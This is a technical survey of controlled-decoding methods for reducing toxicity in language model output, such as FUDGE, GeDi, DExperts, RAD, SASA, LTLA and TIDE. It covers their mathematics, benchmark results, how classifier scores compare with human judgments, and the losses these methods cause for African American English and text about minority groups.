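| λ | A | B | C | Toxic endings | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 17.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 3.6% | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.61 |

The rule changes the tokens' relative odds only when their V differs. Token A's chance of a clean ending is 0.3 higher than B's, so at λ = 5 the rule multiplies the odds of A against B by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If all three tokens had the same V, however low, the rule would change nothing. This limits what a decoder can do at a single step after an abusive prompt, because most of the likely next tokens may have equally low V.

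### How to train a prefix scorer

The true V is an average over every possible ending, and there are far too many endings to compute it directly. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) estimates it from finished samples. It labels each complete text, then uses every opening of that text as a training example with the same label. A 20-token insult becomes 20 examples marked toxic, the first of which may be just the word "You".

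Such labels are often misleading for a single text but right on average. If 172 of 1,000 samples with the same opening end up toxic, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.828, the share that ended clean. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, training on these labels leads to the same scorer as training on the true V. The proof requires the original model to have written the samples.

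Predicting how a text will end is different from judging what has been written so far. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the system had to complete a couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have put the rhyme too early, so the system wrote "pretty" first and then "clear". Similarly, a good toxicity scorer should penalise an opening that usually leads to an insult, even if the opening contains no offensive word.

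Mudgal and colleagues' own training method, CD-Q, uses estimates from one token ahead instead of final labels. The V of the text so far must equal the average V after each possible next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.828. Training moves the scorer's estimate for the current text towards the average of its own estimates one token later. The actual reward is used only at the end of a text, and its influence gradually spreads back to earlier tokens.

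This technique is called bootstrapping. In the example, its target would be close to 0.828 once the later estimates were good, which is much less noisy than a FUDGE label of 0 or 1. CD-Q can also learn from texts that the original model did not write, provided the trainer can look up that model's next-token probabilities. But the scorer starts by learning from its own bad estimates. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid bootstrapping in *Q♯* for this reason, calling it notoriously unstable in deep networks.

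Zhou and colleagues also point out that a scorer trained on text from the original model may be accurate on that text but less so on the openings that the steered decoder produces. In their method, the steered model writes the first part of a training text and the original model finishes it, so the scorer learns from the kind of openings it will have to score in use. The trainers repeat the process as the scorer improves.

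### Choosing tokens, blocks or whole answers

The central rule works token by token. Best-of-K instead generates K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no prefix scorer, because the reward model scores only finished text. It also needs no access to the language model's probabilities.

If no two answers tie, the drift of best-of-K follows from the ranking alone. Give each possible answer a number u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that scores below it. For a single random answer, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of K answers, the density at u is K · u^(K−1), which favours high values. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

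ln K − (K − 1) / K

The formula gives 0.64 nats for K = 4 and 2.93 for K = 50. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper limit, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good one every time, which is a drift of 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as K increases. The formula can also greatly overstate the drift when the reward only labels text as clean or toxic, because ties are then common.

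Best-of-K becomes inefficient when an answer is long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, in a simple model where the reward is spread over many independent parts, the number of drafts needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with the number of parts. This is because good and bad luck tend to even out within each draft. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each with an even chance of being good. With four complete drafts, the chance that at least one has ten good sentences is only 0.4%. Writing four versions of each sentence and keeping the best takes the same amount of text, but the chance that all ten sentences are good rises to 52%.

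Mudgal and colleagues propose blockwise control, which applies this idea with a prefix scorer. The model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the decoder keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats from there. In their experiments, blockwise control matched the reward of best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. Users also see text sooner, because the first block can appear after M tokens, whereas best-of-K must complete all its drafts first.

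Each selection adds drift, so the upper limit for blockwise control is the formula above times the number of blocks. With K = 4, a 128-token answer generated in blocks of 32 can drift by up to 2.5 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among four complete answers. Blockwise control therefore steers the output more strongly than best-of-K at the same K. It also depends on scoring unfinished text, which is harder to do accurately than scoring a complete answer.

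### Gradients from a classifier

One of the earliest methods for large transformers does not multiply probabilities directly. PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changes the model's internal record of the text so far. A transformer stores a set of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it has processed, and uses them to compute the next logits. PPLM attaches a small classifier to the model and calculates which changes to the stored numbers would make the desired attribute more likely:

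ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of ln P(attribute | H + ΔH)

H is the stored record, ΔH is the change to it, α is the step size and γ controls how far the method evens out large and small gradients. PPLM repeats this update 3 to 10 times per token, recomputes the logits from the altered record and then draws a token. To reduce toxicity, it moves against the gradient of a toxicity classifier. PPLM leaves the model's weights unchanged but needs access to its internals.

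Dathathri and colleagues warn that following the gradient alone soon produces unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier. PPLM therefore penalizes KL divergence from the original model. It also blends the altered probabilities p̃ with the original ones p by sampling from a distribution proportional to p̃^γ · p^(1−γ), with a separate γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

### Bayes' rule with an attribute model

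FUDGE relies on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each next token on the condition that the finished text has a desired attribute:

P(z | text so far, clean) ∝ P(z | text so far) · P(clean | text so far and z)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the decoder has to rescale the results. The first factor on the right comes from the original model and the second from the prefix scorer. In the worked example, FUDGE would multiply the probabilities by 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99, and the new probabilities after rescaling would be 0.54, 0.22 and 0.24.

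A scorer of this kind has to examine each candidate token separately, so Yang and Klein consider only the 200 most probable. GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoids this cost by using a language model as the classifier. They train a small model to write either clean or toxic text, depending on a control code at the start. If the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

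P(clean | x) = P⁺(x) / (P⁺(x) + P⁻(x))

where P⁺(x) and P⁻(x) are the probabilities of the text x under the clean and toxic codes. One run of the model with each code covers every possible next token, so GeDi needs two runs per step however large the vocabulary is.

Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both codes, and the next token has a probability of 2% under the clean code and 8% under the toxic one. With that token added, the chance that the text is clean is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20%. GeDi raises this chance to a power ω, which is greater than 1 for stronger control, and multiplies the original model's probability for the token by the result. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust for the length of the text and discard some of the candidate tokens least likely to be clean.

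GeDi's 20% is the probability that this opening comes from the clean part of the training collection rather than the toxic part, whereas V is the probability that the original model will finish the text cleanly. The two can differ if, for example, the collection consists of online comments and the model is writing a news report.

### A clean expert and a toxic expert

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, uses two separate small models. They trained one on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and the other on comments that at least half of the annotators had. At each step, the decoder adds the difference between the two models' logits to the main model's logits:

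new logits = u + α · (u⁺ − u⁻)

Here u comes from the main model, u⁺ from the clean expert and u⁻ from the toxic one. The formula amounts to multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the experts' probabilities for that token. A token that is equally likely under both experts gets a factor of 1. With α = 2, the token with a probability of 2% under the clean expert and 8% under the toxic one gets a factor of (1/4)² = 1/16.

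A model trained on online comments tends to write like a commenter, even when the prompt calls for another style. Dividing one expert's probabilities by the other's cancels out what they have in common, including this style, and leaves mainly the difference between clean and toxic comments. Liu and colleagues also truncate the main model's distribution before applying the experts. Otherwise, a large ratio could make an absurd token likely, because the main model's estimates are unreliable for low-probability tokens.

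The method can work without a clean expert if the main model takes its place, in which case the formula becomes (1 + α)u − αu⁻. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, use a formula of the same form to define contrastive decoding in general. This family of methods also includes several attempts to reduce hallucination.

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies the contrast to probabilities instead of logits. Its method, DetoxiGen, replaces each token's probability P under the main model with P + α(P − P⁻), where P⁻ is the token's probability under a toxic model. It then sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. If the main model gives a token 10%, the toxic model gives it 30% and α is 5, the result is 0.1 + 5(0.1 − 0.3) = −0.9, so the token's probability becomes zero. DExperts can make a token very unlikely but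 does not set its probability to zero. DetoxiGen's toxic model is the main model with 100 trained "virtual tokens" in front of the text, so it adds very few parameters.

### A reward model

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) presents RAD, a method with the same form as the central rule. A small reward model takes the text so far with each of the k most probable tokens added and gives it a score ρ between 0 and 1. The decoder then multiplies that token's probability by e^(βρ). The reward model learns from every opening of a labelled text, much as FUDGE does, but longer openings get more weight. In a 20-token text, the error on the complete text counts 20 times as much as the error on the first token.

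Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity model on two million human comments, so it predicts how toxic a comment will be if a person finishes it, rather than if the language model does. The proof for FUDGE-style training doesn't cover this case because it requires samples from the language model. The two predictions will often agree, but probably less well when the language model is a polite assistant that rarely writes like a commenter.

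*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses the kind of reward model that developers already have from preference training. It adds the language model's score for each candidate token to the reward for the text including that token, multiplied by a weight w. The decoder then either picks the token with the highest total or samples from a softmax over the totals of the k most probable candidates.

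These reward models learned to compare complete answers, but ARGS applies them to fragments. For example, "She called him an idiot and" might continue "was wrong to do so", but the reward model scores only the insult. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) argues that this mismatch can lead to poor choices, and reports better results from a reward model trained on partial text. In Khanov and colleagues' own tests, the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. They suggest that a large w may favour short-term reward over the quality of the whole answer.

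The table lists the factor by which each method multiplies the main model's probabilities. The factor for ARGS applies when the temperature is 1 and the language model's score is its logit. PPLM is missing because it changes the stored record instead.

| Method | Factor | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Central rule | e^(λV) | Expected reward if the original model finishes |
| FUDGE | P(clean) | Classifier trained on openings of finished texts |
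| GeDi | P(clean)^ω | One small language model with two control codes |
| DExperts | (P⁺ / P⁻)^α | Two small language models |
| RAD | e^(βρ) | Reward model trained on openings |
| ARGS | e^(wr) | Reward model trained on complete answers |

The first tests of these methods mainly used models that are old or small by current standards. PPLM and FUDGE were first tested on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, and ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, though Deng and Raffel also steered LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. The formulas don't depend on a model's size or age, but they require its next-token probabilities and usually a scorer that divides text into the same tokens.

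### The link to reinforcement learning

Controlled decoding and some kinds of fine-tuning aim at almost the same result. In reinforcement learning, a developer changes a model's weights to increase the average reward of its answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone would drive the model to write only its single highest-scoring text, or a few texts if there is a tie. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

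average reward − β · KL(new model, original model)

Here the KL divergence compares probabilities of whole answers. The algebra that proved the central rule shows that the best possible model gives an answer y the probability

π*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and 1/β plays the part of λ. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as new evidence. Fine-tuning looks for weights that bring the model close to π*. Decoding methods try to draw samples from π*, or something near it, without changing the weights.

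To sample from π* one token at a time, the decoder needs the right factor for each token. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it as the average of e^(r/β) over the ways the original sampler might finish the text. With λ = 1/β, the two rules are:

- Tokenwise rule: multiply p(z) by e^(λ · average reward).
- Whole-answer rule: multiply p(z) by the average of e^(λ · reward).

The two factors differ only in that the whole-answer factor averages over possible endings after taking the exponential, while the other averages before. If every ending after a token has the same reward, the factors are equal. Otherwise the whole-answer factor is larger, and for small λ the logarithms of the factors differ by about λ²/2 times the variance of the reward across those endings. Compared with the other rule, the whole-answer rule therefore favors tokens whose endings vary in reward.

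The tokenwise rule assumes that the original model takes over after the next token. That assumption is false when the decoder applies the rule at every step, because the decoder will have more chances to steer the text later. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise goal is more restrictive than the whole-answer goal behind common forms of fine-tuning.

The worked example shows the difference if exactly one more token determines whether the text is clean. The decoder now controls both steps, and λ is again 5.

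| Method | First token: A, B, C | Toxic endings | Total drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 17.2% | 0 |
| Tokenwise rule | 0.57, 0.08, 0.36 | 0.08% | 0.27 |
| Whole-answer rule | 0.54, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.14% | 0.18 |
| Best of 4 answers | 0.54, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.09% | 0.18 |
| FUDGE with a perfect scorer | 0.54, 0.22, 0.24 | 0 | 0.19 |

At the same λ, the tokenwise rule leaves slightly less toxicity than the whole-answer rule but causes 50% more drift. Raising λ to about 5.6 in the whole-answer rule would match the tokenwise rule's toxicity with only 0.18 nats of drift. The tokenwise rule causes unnecessary drift at the first token by almost never choosing B, even though 60% of B's endings are clean and the decoder could have picked those at the next step.

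Best-of-K does well here because it makes clean answers more likely as a group without changing their probabilities relative to each other. This holds when the reward only distinguishes clean from toxic answers and ties are broken at random. The whole-answer rule has the same effect, so best-of-4 gives exactly the same distribution as that rule with λ at about 5.5.

Zhou and colleagues proved that, in some simple cases, the tokenwise rule fails to maximise the reward or drifts too far, even with a perfect scorer. Their method uses the whole-answer factor instead. With a clean-or-toxic reward, this factor is 1 + V · (e^λ − 1), so the same prefix scorer can supply V without extra training. With a graded reward, the scorer has to predict the distribution of possible rewards, not just their average.

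The distinction may matter less in practice than in theory. *PoEM* (2026) combines several fine-tuned models during decoding to predict what reinforcement learning would produce. Its decoder rescales the probabilities at every token, so its output differs somewhat from the exact whole-answer combination. Correcting for this difference barely changed the reward, and the uncorrected decoder was closer to the target model in all six settings. The experiment did not use a prefix scorer, so it is only indirect evidence about the central rule.

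### What a perfect scorer could do

With a perfect scorer, FUDGE would remove toxicity completely. Let c(x) be the true chance that the original model finishes the text x cleanly. The average of c over all possible next tokens is the current c(x), so rescaling means dividing by c(x), and the new probability of token z is

p(z) · c(x with z added) / c(x)

To find the probability of a complete text y, we multiply these terms for all its tokens. Each c in the middle appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel, leaving

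p(y) · c(y) / c(prompt)

A finished text is either clean or toxic, so c(y) is 1 or 0. Controlled decoding therefore gives every toxic text a probability of zero and makes every clean text more likely by the same factor. In the example, c(prompt) is 0.828, so each clean text becomes 1.21 times as likely. The drift is −ln 0.828 = 0.19 nats, the minimum for any method that removes all toxicity.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. For any non-negative weighting of finished texts, the ideal score for an opening is the average weight of the finished texts it could lead to. A weight of 1 for clean texts and 0 for toxic ones gives FUDGE, and a weight of e^(λr) gives the whole-answer rule. The whole-answer rule leaves some toxicity at any finite λ, because a toxic text still has a weight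 of 1, compared with e^λ for a clean one.

Generating whole answers until one passes a perfect filter would produce the same distribution as FUDGE with a perfect scorer. Filtering would take 1.2 drafts on average in the example, but 100 for a prompt that led to toxic text 99% of the time. FUDGE would need only one draft in either case. Neither method can help if the original model can't produce a clean continuation.

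The toxicity that remains under this rule must therefore come from imperfect scores or from shortcuts in applying them. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE cannot guarantee the desired attribute because its predictor is approximate and it considers only 200 candidates.

The scorer may have learned from a classifier that mislabels finished text. If that classifier passes one toxic text in ten, a scorer that predicts its labels perfectly will let the decoder remove only the other nine, and 2% of the output will still be toxic. False alarms also cause harm. If the classifier always flags harmless sentences that mention gay people, as early versions of Perspective API tended to do, the steered model will stop writing them.

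The scorer may also be wrong about where an opening leads, even if the judge of finished text is reliable. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers picked the more helpful and harmless of two finished answers about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues' method can compensate for some of these mistakes. It develops several drafts at once, regularly dropping those that score poorly and copying those that score well. It then weights the finished drafts by their actual rewards, so a bad intermediate score matters less as the number of drafts grows.

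Strong steering can increase the effect of the scorer's errors, because the decoder favours tokens with high scores even when those scores are wrong. If one of 200 candidates is scored far too high, a decoder with a large λ will tend to select it. The penalty for drift partly protects against this by keeping the text close to what the original model would write, where a scorer trained on that model's output is most reliable.

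## How much does controlled decoding reduce toxicity, and what is lost?

With GPT-2 and harmless prompts, the best decoding methods remove nearly all the toxicity that a classifier can detect. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 falls from about 20% to 1%. The methods work less well on abusive prompts, their results on newer models are uneven, and the text they produce is usually less fluent. Some also make a model much worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups.

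### GeDi, DExperts and RAD

The usual test gives GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and, as in 2020, samples 25 short continuations per prompt. Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Researchers measure fluency by the text's perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, with lower perplexity being better. They measure diversity by dividing the number of different word pairs by the total number of words, so repetitive text scores lower. Niu and colleagues report results for the older methods alongside those for their own, DetoxiGen.

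| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| GeDi (2020) | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts (2021) | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| DetoxiGen (2024) | 0.254 | 11.5% | 27.5 | 0.86 |

GeDi cut the toxicity probability by more than half but also more than doubled perplexity. DExperts removed three quarters of the toxicity and raised perplexity by only 27%. Diversity hardly changed, although this measure would not detect text that had drifted off topic.

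RAD (2023) has much lower toxicity scores in later tests than the methods above, but the scores probably aren't directly comparable because the classifier seems to have changed. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025), RAD reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 19.1% to 1.2%, whereas the older figure for the model without any control was 52.0%. The paper also lists DExperts at 2.1% instead of 12.8%, and GeDi at 5.5% instead of 21.7%. The perplexities of both match the older figures to two decimal places, so these are probably the same texts, scored again by a newer version of the Perspective API. If so, the sixfold drop in DExperts' measured toxicity is due entirely to retraining the classifier.

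### SASA: a boundary inside the model

Ko and colleagues' own method, SASA, needs no second model. A transformer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, from which it computes the next logits. Ko and colleagues ran two million human comments through the model, recorded this list at the end of each comment, and calculated a flat boundary between the toxic and the clean ones. The signed distance of a text x from the boundary is

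m(x) = w · (g(x) − b) / ‖w‖, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

Here g(x) is the model's list of numbers for x, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for clean and toxic comments, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together within each group. A positive distance means the text is on the clean side.

At each step, SASA appends each candidate token to the text in turn and computes the resulting distance. A softmax turns the distances into shares that add up to 1, and the decoder adds β times a token's share to its logit. This is the central rule of controlled decoding, with the share in place of the expected reward V. At β = 500, if one token's share is one percentage point higher than another's, its odds relative to that token are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. In one example, a hostile prompt ends with "I wish you", and SASA lowers the probability of "die" from 3% to 0.3%.

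The table shows toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with β = 500 for both methods. The "challenging" prompts are a set of about 1,200 that reliably led the models of 2020 to write toxic text. Perplexity was measured using a larger model from the same family.

| Model and prompts | No control | RAD | SASA | Perplexity (no control, RAD, SASA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, harmless | 19.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 6.6, 10.1, 12.1 |
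| Llama 2 7B, harmless | 19.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 5.1, 6.4, 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, challenging | 97.4% | 49.9% | 44.7% | 5.3, 7.3, 7.2 |

Relative to their own baselines, SASA raised perplexity by 83%, RAD by 52% and DExperts by 27%. Ko and colleagues count SASA among the most fluent methods because its perplexity on GPT-2 Large was 12.1, compared with 32.4 for DExperts. Those two figures are not comparable. The same uncontrolled model had a perplexity of 6.6 in their runs and 25.5 in the older runs, so the calculations must have differed. Ko and colleagues did not report diversity.

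The 44.7% for challenging prompts implies that at least 2.3% of single continuations were toxic, compared with at least 13.6% without control. Much of the remaining toxicity seems to have been swearing. When Ko and colleagues also banned 403 words, the toxicity probability fell to 8.0%, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. Even without the ban, SASA can avoid an insult by changing the meaning of the text. One prompt quotes a man's abusive message up to the words "you have no". Llama 2 continues with more abuse, while SASA writes "idea what it's like to live with an eating disorder".

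SASA worked better on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the toxicity probability on challenging prompts from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model's representations separate toxic from clean text more clearly. The result could also be explained by post-training having already made clean continuations more likely, which gave the decoder better candidates to choose from.

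### LTLA: looking ahead with a simpler model

SASA evaluates only the text written so far. To predict how the text will end, *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model. This model moves through a fixed set of hidden states, typically 4,096 in the paper, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. What comes next depends only on the current state, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text and sum exactly over every possible continuation, which is not feasible with a transformer.

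A hidden Markov model captures context poorly. It predicted almost the same words after "they fired the coach after just one" as it did when "employee" replaced "coach". LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead) therefore uses the language model to supply the probabilities of the current hidden state, and uses the hidden Markov model only to predict later tokens. A small classifier rates the toxicity of the possible continuations. To allow an exact sum over those continuations, it gives each token a separate weight, much like a graded list of bad words, so it cannot recognise an insult made of individually harmless words.

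LTLA cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015 (the paper's summary calls this average toxicity) and its average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and diversity fell from 0.87 to 0.85. TRACE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, had already reached a toxicity probability of 0.016 and an average maximum toxicity of 0.163 with an ordinary hidden Markov model, so LTLA's better use of context added very little to detoxification.

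Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare LTLA's 1.5% with 12.8% for DExperts, but the DExperts score comes from the older classifier. Rescoring lowers it to 2.1%, which suggests that LTLA's lead is much smaller.

They also tested continuations of 1,000 tokens, which few others have done. Steering reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 with almost no change in perplexity or diversity, so its effect evidently lasts beyond a sentence or two. But the uncontrolled model's toxicity score was no higher over 1,000 tokens than over short continuations, even though a longer text has more chances to include an insult, so the classifier may overlook a single insult in a long text.

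LTLA reduced toxicity much less on Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter assistant that can describe images. Yidou-Weng and colleagues had the model write 25 captions of up to 32 tokens for each meme in a set of hateful memes.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.249 | 2.36 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 0.224 | 2.46 |
| LTLA | 0.188 | 3.56 |

On the same measure, LTLA removed 61% of the toxicity from GPT-2 Large but only 24% from Qwen2-VL. It also raised perplexity by 51% on Qwen2-VL, compared with 17% on GPT-2 Large. The most likely reason is that Qwen2-VL gives the decoder few likely tokens to choose from. Its perplexity of 2.4 is roughly what a model would have if it chose between two or three equally likely tokens at each step, whereas GPT-2 Large's corresponds to about 26. If all the likely tokens lead to a similar caption, reweighting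 them changes little unless the decoder selects unlikely ones, which makes the text less fluent.

The task may also have been harder, because an accurate caption for a hateful meme may have to repeat its text, and the toxicity classifier was trained on web sentences instead of captions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a compressed version of the hidden Markov model to cover a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. They changed the model, the task and the look-ahead model at once, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

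### Changing the prompt's embeddings instead

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave both the weights and the decoding alone. Their method, TIDE, alters the embeddings of the prompt, which are the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. TIDE adds random noise to the embeddings, generates a continuation, and asks the Perspective API how toxic it is. After 8 or 16 such trials, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

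g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

X stands for the embeddings, Φ for the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ for the noise in trial i, μ for its size and N for the number of trials. TIDE takes a step in the opposite direction and repeats this until the score drops below 0.5. The changes are so small that converting the altered embeddings back into tokens always returns the original prompt.

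Saglam and Kalogerias also reran RAD and SASA, a rare independent check. The table gives toxicity probabilities on the challenging prompts, with 25 continuations at a temperature of 1 and β = 100 for RAD and SASA. Qwen3 4B dates from 2025.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Perplexity | Qwen3 4B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 99.1% | 7.7 | 63.7% | 7.6 |
| SASA | 44.3% | 13.6 | 59.5% | 6.9 |
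| RAD | 22.6% | 12.2 | 49.2% | 7.1 |
| TIDE | 0% | 14.0 | 0% | 7.9 |

SASA's result on GPT-2 Large is close to the 42.7% that Ko and colleagues reported at the same setting. RAD did far better than the 62.9% they reported, apparently because Saglam and Kalogerias used an improved implementation. SASA's lead over RAD therefore seems to depend on which implementation of RAD is used. Both methods reduced toxicity much less on Qwen3 than on GPT-2.

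The comparison changes at a temperature of 0.1 with three continuations per prompt, where RAD cut Qwen3's toxicity probability from 29.5% to 5.4% and that of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 61.7% to 6.9%. The smaller number of continuations explains only part of RAD's better result on Qwen3, because a 5.4% risk over three continuations would mean at most 37% over 25, and the measured figure at a temperature of 1 was 49.2%. Raising β from 100 to 500 reduced Qwen3's figure further, to 2.3%, but increased perplexity from 7 to 47.

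SASA had almost no effect at the low temperature. On GPT-2 Large, it reduced the toxicity probability only from 63.9% to 62.1%. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature, which concentrates nearly all the probability on one token. This can't be the whole reason, because RAD worked under the same conditions. RAD scores each candidate token separately between 0 and 1, whereas SASA's scores must add up to 1 across all candidates, which may leave the differences between them too small to displace a highly probable token.

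TIDE's perfect score at a temperature of 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the method searches until the Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the evaluation uses the same API and threshold to decide whether the text is toxic. As a check, the researchers regraded the low-temperature texts with Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, at similar perplexity, TIDE's lead over RAD shrank from 0.156 against 0.209 with Perspective to 0.114 against 0.121 with Detoxify. TIDE kept its lead on Qwen3, with 0.091 against 0.237, though RAD ran at its weakest setting there.

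Best-of-K with the same classifier would be a fairer baseline for TIDE. At a temperature of 1, each TIDE step uses 72 scored continuations. For over a third of the challenging prompts, Qwen3 wrote nothing toxic in 25 tries, so picking the least toxic of 72 drafts might work about as well as TIDE.

### Do people agree with the classifier?

TIDE is an extreme case of a common problem. SASA and DetoxiGen learn from comments that Jigsaw published with toxicity labels, and Jigsaw also runs the Perspective API, which scores the output of both methods. LTLA's classifier learned directly from Perspective scores. A method can therefore improve its score by avoiding any text that classifiers like these rate as toxic, even when the text is harmless.

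In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared classifier scores with human judgments. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter base model and tried three interventions, alone and together: training the model only on documents with low toxicity scores, PPLM, and a draft filter. The filter generates up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier labels clean, or the least toxic if none is. The table shows toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations of 20 tokens.

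| Intervention | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Training on the cleanest 22% of documents | 17% | 41% |
| Draft filter | 5% | 31% |
| Clean training and draft filter | 1% | 8% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

The draft filter is the simplest kind of controlled decoding, and it easily beat the more elaborate PPLM.

For the human study, Welbl and colleagues sampled 300 continuations from each version of the model. They oversampled continuations with high toxicity scores and corrected for this in the averages. At least three people rated each text. Their average ratings roughly tracked the classifier's as both fell, so the methods did reduce toxicity as people see it.

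Human raters often considered texts harmless even though they still scored high for toxicity after strong detoxification. This is partly because real toxicity is rare. The draft filter probably contributes too, because it has already removed what its own classifier recognises as toxic, so the texts that the Perspective API still flags are often ones on which the two classifiers disagree. Once a method's toxicity probability is down to 1% or 2%, further improvement in the score may make little difference to readers.

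The raters did not always agree with each other either. For the unmodified model, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Welbl and colleagues also criticise the 20-token limit used in most of these experiments. A text this short often gives too little context to judge, and it may end mid-word. For example, "assistant" cut off after three letters may look like swearing. The researchers repeated the automatic tests with longer texts and complete sentences and found similar results overall, though people and the classifier tended to agree more.

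### Losses for minority groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested how detoxification affects harmless text. It applied four techniques to GPT-2 Medium: fine-tuning on clean comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten drafts. The paper then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in what it calls White-Aligned English, and on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting that kind of writing.

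Fine-tuning, PPLM and GeDi raised perplexity on all three sets, but more on the tweets in African American English and those mentioning minorities. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 for White-Aligned English and by 4.3 for the tweets mentioning minorities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, this ratio grew to almost 400. The filter was left out of this test because it only selects among finished drafts and does not change the model's probabilities.

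They also had each system continue 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All four techniques reduced toxicity, and all except fine-tuning made the text less fluent. The damage was worse for African American English, where every detoxified system tended to change the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often with these prompts as with the White-Aligned English ones. The sample of 100 prompts is small, but the result agrees with the perplexity test.

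Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four techniques used. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments are about minorities, so classifiers trained on these labels learn the same biases as the Perspective API. The bias affects which "clean" examples are chosen for fine-tuning and how the scorer rates text during decoding. Welbl and colleagues also found that their interventions reduced the model's coverage of text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Neither study tested preference training or reinforcement learning, the methods that shape current assistants, so the size of the loss in those models could be quite different.

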